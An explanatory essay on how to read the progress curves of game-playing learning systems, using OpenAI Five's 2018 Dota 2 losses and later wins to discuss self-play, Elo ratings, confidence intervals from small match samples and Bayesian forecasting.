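# Whether a game AI's early weakness predicts its eventual strength: how to read the progress curves of learning systems

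## What a progress curve is, and what a lost match shows of it

AI researchers have long tested their programs on competitive games, because games have fixed rules, a clear winner and human experts to compare with. Many of the strongest game programs are learning systems, which develop their strategy through practice rather than having it written by their developers. Such a system starts out playing very badly and improves over days or months. During training, its developers often stage a demonstration match against strong humans to show how good it has become, and sometimes the system loses.

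In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games of Dota 2 to professionals in Vancouver. The AI company OpenAI had built the system to play this video game, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2* reported the view of Mike Cook, a games researcher, that the bots were very good from moment to moment but bad at "macro-level decisions". Others went further and concluded that such bots would never learn to think strategically. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the games "a snapshot of current progress", in a remark that the pseudonymous writer gwern collected at the time. The commentators and Brockman disagreed about whether the losses showed a limit of the system or a stage in its learning.

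### How a system learns by playing itself

The player inside such a system is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million. The network takes in a description of the game at one moment and gives a probability for each available action, and the program picks an action according to those probabilities. The parameters are random at the start, so the system plays randomly at first.

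In self-play the network controls both sides. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that actions that led to better results than expected become more probable and the others less so. A good result means winning, though developers often add smaller rewards, such as points for gathering resources. The adjusted network then plays itself again, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. It needs no human games to copy, but it must play an enormous number of its own. OpenAI announced in June 2018 that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

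Developers vary this method. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, adds a search that looks several moves ahead. The network plays better with the search than alone, and it learns from those better games.

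The parameters are numbers, so developers can save them at any time. A saved copy is called a checkpoint, and it can play on its own at the strength the system had when the copy was saved. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex and saved 2,800 checkpoints. Humans in a demonstration match normally play against a checkpoint. It responds to their moves but doesn't learn from them, because its parameters stay fixed during the game.

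Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For large systems the usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Berner and colleagues calculate that OpenAI Five used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or nearly 7 × 10^22 operations. Jones's largest Hex runs used around 10^17 operations, which one graphics card can do in a few hours. Compute is often a better measure of practice than elapsed time. OpenAI Five's ten months included only 180 days of training, because the team had to restart and go back to earlier versions.

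### Putting a number on strength

A progress curve plots playing strength against training time, training compute or calendar time. Strength in a game has no natural unit, since a result always depends on the opponent, and most researchers therefore use the Elo rating, which comes from chess. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then

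P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead d | 10^(−d/400) | P(win) | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | two games in three |
| 240 | 0.25 | 0.80 | four games in five |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 999 games in 1,000 |

Every additional 120 points between two players doubles the odds against the weaker one, so the odds are 2 to 1 at 120 points, 4 to 1 at 240, and about 1,000 to 1 at 1,200. A system 1,200 points below the professionals wins about one game in a thousand, and at 120 points below it wins one in three. Spectators who watch a single game will most likely see a loss in both cases, so the system can improve a great deal without their noticing.

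Developers draw the curve by having checkpoints play one another. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero to those games, reports a tournament at one second per move between successive versions and an established program whose rating was already public. Jones ran 1,024 games between every pair of checkpoints. OpenAI measured each new version against a fixed pool of older players using TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo. A gap of about 8.3 TrueSkill points means an 80% win rate, the same as a gap of 240 Elo points.

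Only differences in rating matter in these systems, so the zero can go anywhere. Jones put it at perfect play and OpenAI put it at random play, but neither choice shows where humans fall on the scale. To find that out, the AI has to play humans, preferably many times. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, got its rating on an online strategy game from 1,147 games. A demonstration match provides the same kind of information, but much less of it.

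### Level, slope and ceiling

Three properties of the curve matter for a forecast: the level, which is how strong the system is now; the slope, which is how fast it is improving; and the ceiling, which is the strength at which it would stop improving.

Suppose two game-playing systems, A and B, are both rated 2,760 when they play professionals rated 3,000. At 240 points behind, each should win one game in five, and both lose in equally close games. A has been gaining 10 points a month and B 120. If those rates hold and the professionals' ratings don't change, four months later A is rated 2,800 and wins about 24% of its games, while B is rated 3,240 and wins 80%. Spectators could not have told from the original match which system was improving faster.

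The slope alone does not show which system will end up stronger either. If B's curve flattens at 2,900, B quickly passes A but stops at a win rate of 36% against the professionals, while A, if it keeps improving at its slow rate, matches the professionals after two years. Estimating the slope requires measuring the level in the same way on at least two dates. The ceiling is harder to estimate, because a curve that is still rising does not show where it will end. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which compares learning methods on the video game StarCraft II, treats final performance as a fair basis for comparison only once each method has stopped improving and has had enough compute to reach that point.

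Even the level a program shows depends on the conditions of play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that he had a head start of two stones and would not say he could do it consistently. The result therefore doesn't show KataGo's level in an even game. Thinking time can matter even more. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) quotes two ratings for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor: 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 with search. By the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1, with no further training.

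### A limit, or too little training

A lost match shows roughly how strong the system was under the conditions of that day. People who infer more from the loss usually look at how the system lost, and this is where the two readings differ.

The case for a limit is that a system learns only from what happens in its games, and in self-play the system itself determines most of what happens. It learns nothing from a plan that neither side tries, however many games it plays. Sahni (2018) made this argument in *OpenAI Five and the limits of self-play*, a few weeks after the Vancouver games. He reasoned that the older versions in the training mix do not help much because they are weaker than the current one. OpenAI also varied the game at random, for instance by changing a character's speed or starting health, but this is a poor substitute for an opponent with a plan to beat the system. Human professionals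 can work out a system's style during a match and prepare a counter, while the system goes on playing what it learned. On this view, ten times more training would only polish the same style. gwern had a similar worry and asked whether further training would be "like squeezing a balloon", but also gave the system decent odds of winning the following year.

Some methods seem to get stuck. In Mathieu and colleagues' tests, several families of algorithms that do well on small problems could not outperform a program that imitated human players, and some at times failed to win a single game against the weakest opponent. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers gave the methods similar amounts of training where they could, and other methods succeeded. But these systems learned from a fixed collection of human games, so their failure is not direct evidence about self-play.

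Brockman made the opposing case in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, an interview from the days after the defeat. He said that a half-trained network makes errors of every kind, including some that look like a failure to understand the game. Early in the project, a semi-professional tested a bot for the one-against-one version of Dota 2. After the first few games he beat it every time, and he blamed its failures on its strange habits. A week later the bot still had those habits, but he lost to it and never won again.

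This is one anecdote about a simpler game, told by an executive with a stake in the answer. It does distinguish the error that looks worst from the error that loses games, which spectators easily confuse. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, later argued more generally that once a system plays at semi-professional level, reaching professional level is mostly a matter of training time and steady improvement. He was writing with hindsight, and all his examples were systems that their developers had kept training. In August 2018 Brockman himself left the question open, saying it would be "quite a cool finding" if the approach failed to reach the top professionals.

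Both readings can also be right about the same system. Sahni thought that more training would remove some of OpenAI Five's faults and leave others, but he allowed that it might beat the best humans anyway. A permanent blind spot leads to losses only if opponents find it and can exploit it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between them. The easiest to gather comes from old checkpoints. If last month's version does clearly worse than the current one against the same opponents under the same rules, the system was still improving when it lost, although it may yet stop improving before it reaches the professionals' level. One can also follow a particular error through training. Berner and colleagues report that early versions of OpenAI Five forced large fights and could not recover once they fell behind, whereas later versions avoided fights when behind and gathered resources. The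 fault faded as training went on, as one would expect of an undertrained system, though the team was also changing the code during those months.

More expensive tests change one thing at a time. Developers can increase the scale, multiplying the training compute and enlarging the network, while keeping the method the same. If the rating stays flat and the same error persists, the case for a limit becomes much stronger. Developers can instead add the missing strategy to the training games. If the error then disappears quickly, the network was always able to learn the right response, but self-play had not produced the positions that required it.

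Developers who want to win usually change many things at once. Sony's table tennis robot Ace could not outplay professionals in April 2025, but between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven ranked professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) attributes the gain mostly to retraining, but the engineers had also enlarged the networks, revised the rewards and fitted stronger motors. The wins show that the 2025 defeats were not a limit for robots of this kind, but we can't tell from them how far the 2025 design would have got with more practice alone.

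Outsiders seldom have even a system's checkpoints (its saved versions). After the Vancouver games, the public had two recordings and a statement, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), in which the company said it needed more training and bug fixes and still had some hand-written logic to remove. Only OpenAI had the checkpoints that could have been used to test that diagnosis.

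## OpenAI Five: from two losses in August 2018 to beating the world champions

OpenAI kept training the system after Vancouver and later published a record of its matches and the changes made during training. We can use that record to check most of the explanations people gave for the August 2018 losses.

### The game and its restrictions

The Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022) likens Dota 2 to a mixture of chess and basketball. Two teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, from a pool of 117 with different abilities. Heroes earn gold by killing opponents and computer-controlled creatures and by destroying buildings. They spend it on items that make them stronger, so a team that falls behind on gold tends to lose the later fights. A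 courier carries the items from the shop to the heroes. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A monster called Roshan sits at a fixed place on the map, and the team that kills it gets an item that brings one hero back to life. OpenAI Five plays as five copies of the same network, one for each hero. Berner and colleagues calculate that it chooses an action about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game.

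OpenAI started with a much simpler version of Dota 2. In June 2018, when the system beat teams of employees and spectators, both sides had to use the same five heroes, and the game left out Roshan, invisibility, and wards, which are items that reveal part of the map. By August, according to Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), OpenAI had restored Roshan and wards and raised the number of available heroes to 18. It had also slowed the system's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

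OpenAI kept one large restriction until a few days before The International, the annual world championship, held that year in Vancouver. Every hero had its own courier, which opponents could not kill, whereas in normal Dota 2 a team shares a single courier that can be killed. The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI Five's whole style of play depended on this.

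### The match record

The table follows the list of major matches in Berner and colleagues' paper, with game lengths rounded to the minute.

| Date | Opponent | Score | Minutes per game | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2018 | Benchmark team (public) | 2–1 | 22, 25, 36 | Five couriers; teams chose heroes in turn, but the audience chose OpenAI Five's in game 3 |
| 9 Aug 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | 17, 49, 39 | Five couriers; teams chose heroes |
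| 22 Aug 2018 | paiN Gaming (public) | 0–1 | 52 | One courier; set line-ups |
| 23 Aug 2018 | Chinese stars (public) | 0–1 | 46 | One courier; set line-ups |
| 5 Oct 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | One courier; line-ups from The International in two games |
| 16 Jan 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | One courier; same heroes on both sides in two games |
| 1 Feb 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | One courier; teams chose heroes |
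| 13 Apr 2019 | OG (public) | 2–0 | 38, 21 | One courier; teams chose heroes |

The system won three of its eight games in August and all twelve from October on.

The Benchmark was a public test in San Francisco against five players from the top 0.05% of the ranking, four of whom had played professionally. The human players surrendered the first two games. For the third, OpenAI let the audience pick the system's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a weak lineup. Before that game, the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018). The choice of heroes can therefore decide a game before it starts, which matters when interpreting the later results.

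Four days later OpenAI Five played Team Secret, then the fourth-ranked team on the professional circuit. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the other two. At The International it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and then to a group of Chinese stars. A third party chose the heroes for both games. OpenAI said the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.

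Six weeks after that defeat, the system beat Team Lithium 3–0 in private. The first two games are the closest on record to a repeat of Vancouver, because they used the same version of Dota 2, the single courier and the line-ups from The International. Only the opponent was different, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that. The system then beat SG Esports and Alliance, also in private. Irpan, writing after OpenAI announced these results in April, gives each series as 2–0, so the longer list of games may include some played after a series was decided.

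OG, the last opponent, had won The International in 2018, the tournament at which OpenAI Five lost.

### Was it bad at long-term strategy?

Most commentators in August blamed the losses on poor long-term strategy. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) attributed the first loss to a lack of the long-term strategy that humans had honed, and its report on the second game, *Game over, machines* (2018), largely agreed. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) supported this with numbers showing that the system kept up with the humans on kills but very rarely on gold, because it fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives. The Wire noticed that its heroes stayed together when they should have spread out, and that they used powerful spells on opponents too weak to warrant them.

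This was a fair description of the play. Every game OpenAI Five won in August ended within 25 minutes, and every game it lost lasted more than 35. A system that attacks well and plans badly would produce that pattern, although stronger opponents would also make the games longer.

A month before the losses, Thinking Complete's *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) suggested that training methods or the way researchers represent the task, and possibly the networks themselves, were holding back planning. Some commenters in gwern's discussion thread thought the system needed an additional mechanism for strategy, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses broad goals and then the detailed actions to reach them. OpenAI had expected to need something similar when it began the project.

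OpenAI Five has no separate planner. Any long-term strategy must come out of training, in which the algorithm gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. Later rewards count for less: the system makes a decision every 0.133 seconds, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ (gamma) slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a time horizon:

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

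With a horizon of H seconds, a reward that arrives t seconds after the action counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. The horizon therefore greatly affects the weight of a reward ten minutes away, such as a win that a good early decision made possible.

| Horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.005% | Start of OpenAI Five's training |
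| 3 minutes | 3.6% | Starting point of the horizon experiment |
| 6 minutes | 19% | A later retraining from scratch |
| 14 minutes | 49% | End of OpenAI Five's training |

To test whether a longer horizon helps, Berner and colleagues trained an agent with a three-minute horizon, then continued training copies of it with different horizons. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank towards the end of that range. The ordinary algorithm could therefore learn from consequences many minutes away.

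The dates don't fit the explanation that OpenAI lost because the horizon was too short and won after lengthening it. OpenAI's announcement in June 2018 already described a setting at which a reward loses half its value in five minutes, which is equivalent to a horizon of about seven minutes. gwern noted a tweet from Brockman in the week of the match that put the halving time at 14 minutes. That figure probably refers to the 14-minute horizon in the table, in which case the system that lost in Vancouver already had the longest horizon OpenAI ever gave it. The system retrained from scratch also became as strong with a horizon of only six minutes.

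The system did get better at long games. It beat Lithium twice in games of more than 48 minutes, using the same learning algorithm as before and no new planning mechanism. The final version kept some of the habits that observers had criticised, such as relying heavily on large group fights when it was ahead and moving its heroes around the map more than human teams do.

### The courier and a hurried week

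The rule change seemed an obvious explanation for the losses. Berner and colleagues date the switch to a single courier to 18 August, four days before the first game, while according to OpenAI's post of 23 August, training with it had begun six days earlier. Synced, which interviewed the OpenAI researchers Susan Zhang and Jonathan Raiman, reported that the switch had made the system play worse. "You need to give the experiments time to run," Zhang said. The Wire wrote that the heroes seemed to behave as if they could still get items anywhere.

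OpenAI nevertheless said it did not believe the courier change had caused the losses. The earlier series against Team Secret, a top team, supports this, because the system lost two of the three games even though it still had all five couriers and its heroes came from a normal selection. The courier change may still have made the Vancouver games harder to win.

The team made other late changes besides the courier. According to Berner and colleagues, it thought the system was probably not yet as good as the best humans, so in the last few days it gambled on changes that might bring a surprising improvement. It repeatedly altered the learning rate, which sets how far each round of training moves the parameters. The researchers later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that between the two games the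 team also reduced the rewards for kills and gold so that winning would count for more.

These changes may have weakened the system somewhat, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure by how much. But they are poor evidence of a deeper fault. The rewards, for example, stayed close to the team's initial choice, which Berner and colleagues found worked fairly well.

### Scripts, missing information and bugs

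OpenAI concluded, among other things, that it still had to remove the last hand-written rules from the system, but it never finished doing so. When OpenAI Five beat OG, scripts still decided which items the heroes bought, which items they kept ready for use, which abilities they improved and where the courier went. In December 2018, after the system had already beaten Lithium, OpenAI did let the network make one important decision, whether to pay gold to bring a dead hero back immediately.

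The remaining rules may well have limited the system's strength. Berner and colleagues believe it would have played better without them, but removing them wasn't necessary to beat professionals. In August, Synced listed "unreasonable item choices" among the system's mistakes, but human-written rules chose the items, and self-play could not have improved those rules.

The strange behaviour around the monster Roshan had more mixed causes. The Register described heroes lingering outside its lair. Early in training, Roshan had killed them so reliably that they learned to stay away, so OpenAI gave it a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes very little. According to Synced, the heroes then wasted time going back to check whether Roshan was weak. On 3 October, two days before the Lithium games, OpenAI also began giving the network information about when Roshan would reappear.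 More practice and better information may both have improved its play around Roshan, but the match results don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI had already found in June that a system could beat good humans despite serious bugs in its training code. One bug heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25. The company listed bug fixes among the things it needed after Vancouver, but there is no way to tell how many losses the remaining bugs caused.

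### Too little training

OpenAI (2019) attributes the turnaround to one major change, eight times more training compute. The version that lost at The International had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in a month and a half, while the version that beat OG had played about 45,000 years over ten months. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but those games used newer rules that the August version had not trained on.

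OpenAI's explanation in August, that the system needed more training, best fits what happened later. Brockman had said that the learning curves had not yet levelled off. gwern had suggested that the system might need a more systematic way of exploring strategies, and others had wanted new planning methods, but it beat the world champions without either.

Compute grew eight times, but experience grew only about four and a half times. Part of the difference probably comes from the network, which OpenAI enlarged from 44 to 157 million parameters on 26 August, so that each year of play took more arithmetic to learn from. OpenAI describes training for longer as the only way it had left to increase compute, but it was also training a much larger network. Berner and colleagues list twelve further major changes to the system or the game between that day and the match against OG. The network that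 lost in August might have reached the same level with enough additional practice, but OpenAI did not test this.

The first series win over professionals took less than eight times the compute. The system had completed about 84,000 rounds of training by 18 August and 131,000 by 3 October, just before the Lithium match. That is an increase of roughly half, although the later rounds used the larger network. By April it had completed 220,000. When OpenAI retrained the system from scratch on the finished code, it needed only about a fifth of the original compute. Much of the original eightfold increase therefore went into training while the team was still working out how to build the system.

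### What outsiders could have known

In August 2018, observers had fairly good evidence that OpenAI Five was improving quickly. OpenAI's June announcement reported that on 15 May the system was level with a team of employees who ranked around the middle of all players, and that the 6 June version won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the top 1%. On 5 August, the system beat players in the top 0.05%. These opponents had to play an unfamiliar, simplified game, which made the system look stronger than it was, but OpenAI was also making the game harder over the same months.

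More compute was also likely to come. In *OpenAI Five intro*, his remarks at the Benchmark, Brockman said that the system's computing power would have been impractical two years earlier and that the supply was growing exponentially. After the losses, Wolski said the team would continue.

On 21 August, the day before the first game in Vancouver, Brockman tweeted that the system had lost to Team Secret and, in the previous week, to several non-professional teams. After the Benchmark win, that looked like a step backwards. Brown reported that Brockman also said before the match that most people at OpenAI thought they had less than an even chance. Brockman told The Outline afterwards that the estimate had been 30–40%. The losses in Vancouver were therefore roughly what OpenAI had expected, which made them a weak reason to change one's mind about the system.

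Brockman's rule of thumb, which gwern quoted from an interview with The Verge, was that the team usually began playing opponents at about its own level and overtook them a week or two later. The system did eventually overtake professionals, but more slowly, and it was still losing to them two weeks after the Team Secret series. It learned from games against itself, so a third game against the Chinese team would have taught it nothing about them. PC Gamer had wondered what a third game might have brought, taking Brockman's rule to mean that the system learned to beat a particular opponent by playing against it.

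An outsider also had to take Brockman's word that the learning curves were still rising, and he had an interest in saying so.

After August, the gap between what OpenAI and the public knew became much wider. OpenAI knew by 5 October that its system could beat a professional team three times in a row. The public learned of the private series more than six months later, at the match against OG. Someone making a forecast in March 2019 would have had a seven-month-old record of two losses to go on, while OpenAI had seen ten wins in ten games against professionals. An outsider could therefore reasonably have given the system lower odds than OpenAI would have.

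The published list covers only major matches against strong players and leaves out the losses to non-professional teams that Brockman mentioned. OpenAI Five may have had similar unlisted losses during its run of twelve wins.

### What the win over OG left open

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. It played with one hero fewer than in August 2018, because a new version of the game had greatly changed the abilities of a hero called Lich. Synced had reported in September 2018 that the system would come back to play with all the heroes. OpenAI tried training it with up to 25, but it did not reach professional strength in time.

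Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million different match-ups between two teams of five. The full pool allows more than four billion times as many. A strong player of the 17-hero game might learn the full game with moderately more training, but the match could not show that.

The small pool also gave the system an advantage in choosing heroes. It had practised with random line-ups from this pool for months, and OpenAI used its predictions to estimate the chances of winning every possible match-up in advance. Professionals normally choose from all the game's heroes and know which ones work well in that setting. In the first game against OG, the system's estimate of its own chances rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first pick. Better selection can't fully explain the system's success, since it had also beaten SG Esports twice with the same heroes on both sides.

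OG were the reigning champions but no longer clearly the best team. Irpan noted that one ranking had them eleventh at the time. The match was also only two games long, which is very little evidence of how often the system would win. Team Secret had lost its first game in August, then adjusted to the system's style and won the next two. OG had only one game to adjust. Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance had three or four and still failed to adjust, but each of those series took place on a single day. None of the listed matches gave professionals weeks to study the final version and look for its weaknesses, and OpenAI retired it from competition that month.

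## How much a few games can prove

OpenAI Five's best-known defeat and best-known victory each lasted only two games. That is a small sample of play against strong opponents, and systems of many different strengths could produce the same result.

### From a score to a range of win rates

A system's true win rate p against an opponent is the share of games it would win if the two played forever under the same conditions. A match score is not enough to determine p exactly, but it makes some values implausible. The probability that the system loses two games in a row is (1 − p)². If it is exactly as good as its opponent, p is 50% and the probability of losing 0–2 is 25%. That probability falls to 4% at p = 80% and about 2.5% at p = 84%.

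The exact binomial confidence interval applies this reasoning in both directions. It excludes high win rates that would give a score this bad or worse less than a 2.5% chance, and low win rates that would give a score this good or better less than a 2.5% chance. The remaining rates form a 95% interval. Over many uses, intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

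The table gives the author's calculations from the list of games that Berner and colleagues published. The last column converts the win rates into Elo points.

| Games | Wins | 95% interval | OpenAI Five's rating compared with its opponents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The International, August 2018 | 0 of 2 | 0–84% | at most 290 points higher |
| Team Secret and The International | 1 of 5 | 0.5–72% | between 920 lower and 160 higher |
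| OG, April 2019 | 2 of 2 | 16–100% | at most 290 points lower |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | at least 180 points higher |

The losses in Vancouver could have come from a system far weaker than its opponents or from a clearly stronger one that was unlucky. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) described the contest as a best-of-three, so two losses ended it. A third loss would have lowered the upper limit on the system's win rate only from 84% to 71%.

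The intervals for the 0–2 loss and the 2–0 win overlap from 16% to 84%, so a system that had not improved between August and April could easily have produced both results. The other games make the improvement convincing. From the Team Secret series onwards, OpenAI Five played 17 listed games and lost four, all among the first five. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of that pattern if the losses had fallen at random. Only five of the 2,380 ways to place four losses among 17 games put all four in the first five, so the probability is 5/2,380, or about 0.002. For the August and April matches alone, the same test gives 0.33.

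These calculations treat the games as independent, but games in one series share the same players and usually the same version of the system, so four wins in a day are weaker evidence than four wins in different months. A cautious analyst could count each series as one observation. The record is then three series lost followed by four won, and the probability rises to 1/35, or about 0.03, which is still evidence of a change, but much weaker.

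The rules and the opponents also changed from series to series, and the later opponents may have been easier. Training continued between the series, so the 12 wins belong to at least four different checkpoints, and the lower limit of 74% applies to a kind of average over them. Fisher's test supports the claim that results changed after August, but it doesn't measure how much of the change came from the system.

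### Published intervals, and what they count

Developers seldom publish intervals for their own results. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an exception. It describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that plays Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game like Dota 2. The system played professional teams every week for ten weeks and won 40 of 42 games, which gives an interval of 83.8% to 99.4% for its win rate. The paper also lists DeepMind's StarCraft II system AlphaStar at 10 wins in 11 games (58.7% to 99.7%) and OpenAI Five at 8 in 8 (63.1% to 100%).

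All three cases use the same formula but count games differently. OpenAI Five's eight games are probably the four later series at two games each. They leave out its losses in August 2018, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the finished system. But AlphaStar's total includes a loss by a different system. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program beat the professional TLO 5–0, trained for another week and beat a stronger professional, MaNa, 5–0. The loss came later, when MaNa played a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as humans do and had trained for only seven days.

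The ten wins also came from ten different agents. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that the two professionals faced 11 different agents in 11 games, and that one of them, TLO, was not playing the race (one of three sides in the game) in which he specialises. The Tencent paper labels all these agents "AlphaStar Final", though DeepMind (2019) later called the January version "preliminary". If we separate the two systems, the original agents' 10 wins in 10 games are compatible with a win rate of 69% or more, and the prototype's single loss is compatible with any win rate up to 97.5%.

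Playing more games narrows the interval but doesn't correct errors in how the games were counted. When Tencent opened its system to top-ranked members of the public, it won 627,280 of 642,047 games, which narrowed the interval to between 97.66% and 97.74%. At that size, chance hardly matters, and the remaining doubts are about who chose to play and how seriously they took it. For example, Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games in April 2019, but they counted 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins for the system. Without those games, the figure is 99.0%, a difference larger than the sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points either way.

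Twenty games can be too few to confirm even a large difference. Sony's table tennis robot Ace won seven of 13 games against elite players and one of seven against professionals in its first published tests, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Its chance of winning a game was probably lower against the professionals, but Fisher's test gives a probability of 0.16 for a difference at least this unlikely if that chance had been the same against both groups.

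### How far a loss should move a forecast

Intervals describe how strong the system is now. To get from there to a forecast, we have to ask what each possible future would lead us to expect today. Take someone in August 2018 who thought it equally likely that OpenAI Five would pass the champions within a year and that it would stall below them. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a 0–2 loss:

new odds = old odds × P(0–2 if it will pass) / P(0–2 if it will stall)

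How much a few games can prove depends on how often the system should already be winning under each forecast. The win rates in the first two columns below are illustrative, and the other columns follow from them.

| Current win rate if it will pass | Current win rate if it will stall | Chance of 0–2 if it will pass | Chance of 0–2 if it will stall | Belief in "pass" after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
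| 20% | 20% | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 49% | 64% | 43% |
| 60% | 20% | 16% | 64% | 20% |

In the top row the loss changes nothing, because a system on its way to the championship and a system about to stall would both be losing at this point. The middle row is closest to what OpenAI expected, since Brockman put the team's advance estimate at 30–40%, and in that row the loss moves the forecast by seven percentage points. Only someone who thought that a future champion must already be winning most of its games (the bottom row) should have lowered their forecast sharply after the defeat. Commentators who saw the loss as decisive were in effect making that assumption, and few gave a reason for it.

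A 2–0 win would have moved the middle row more than the loss did, from 50% to 69%, because both forecasts made a win unlikely. A result from a later date can change the estimate even more. By October, a system on course to pass the champions should have improved, perhaps to winning half its games, while a stalled one would still be winning 20%. The improving system would have a 12.5% chance of beating Team Lithium 3–0 and the stalled one 0.8%, so that result raises the probability of "pass" from 43% to 92%. The update is so large because results from two dates give evidence about the rate of improvement. It also assumes that Lithium was as strong as the teams in Vancouver and that we would have heard about a defeat.

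### Close games, long games and the system's own estimates

A recording of a match contains thousands of decisions, so we should be able to learn more from it than from the score. The most obvious thing to look at is the margin. A system that barely loses is probably stronger than one that loses badly, and margins can show improvement before the system wins any games. But people disagreed about how close OpenAI's two Dota 2 games in Vancouver were. OpenAI called both "exciting and close", while Packt's *OpenAI Five loses against humans in Dota 2 at The International 2018* reported that the humans won "quite comfortably", even though the system had killed more heroes than either human team. Kills are a poor measure of the margin because a team wins Dota 2 by destroying a building.

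The length of a game is also a poor guide to strength. Berner and colleagues say that early versions of the system often took more than 45 minutes to lose, so the long defeats in Vancouver are not necessarily a sign of stubborn resistance. Surrenders also made some of the system's wins shorter. Humans gave up in seven of its 15 listed wins between August 2018 and April 2019.

Even an accurate margin measures only how strong the system was on one day, so a close defeat doesn't mean it will win later. Margins against similar opponents several months apart would be more useful, because they would show how fast the system was improving.

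OpenAI had another measure, the system's estimate of its chance of winning. The estimates before the three games of the August Benchmark were 95%, 76.2% and 2.9%, and the system won the first two games and lost the third. The 95% surprised human observers, who thought the line-ups were about even. During the third game, the estimate peaked at 17%.

The network learned to produce these numbers from self-play games, which were cut into segments of about half a minute. In the last segment it learned to predict the actual result, and in each earlier segment it learned to match its own prediction at the segment's end, so information about the result gradually spread back to the start of the game. Because all these games were against versions of itself, an estimate of 95% means that the system would nearly always win from this position if its opponent played as it did. OpenAI was probably relying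 on such estimates when it said that the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes in Vancouver. The humans may have been better than the system at playing from those positions, or the system may have misjudged its chances. Either explanation points to the later stages of the game as the weak part, which we couldn't learn from the score alone, but neither shows whether further training would have fixed it.

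Running one recorded game through many checkpoints shows how a system's predictions change during training. Berner and colleagues did this with the first game against OG, using versions of the system they later retrained from scratch. An early, weak version could already tell, to some extent, which positions were winning, and with more training the predictions moved closer to those of the system that had played the game. This method measures improvement in judging positions, which may not keep pace with improvement in play.

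Estimates can also mislead when the player is human. In July 2026, the Go champion Shin Jin-seo played a three-game series against the program KataGo. According to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, his estimated chance of winning the first game rose above 99% before he made a serious mistake in one corner and lost. With one better move, he might have won the series 3–0 instead of 2–1. Two wins in three games give an interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning a game, which supports his caution about whether he could win consistently.

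### The same mistake again and again

When a system repeats one kind of error, a single game can be a fairly large sample of that error. The standard example is MaNa's win over the AlphaStar prototype, in which he found a way to make it mishandle its army and kept doing so. According to a reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, MaNa was harassing the system with a flying transport, and the system chased it with three units that could not hit flying targets instead of building one that could shoot it down.

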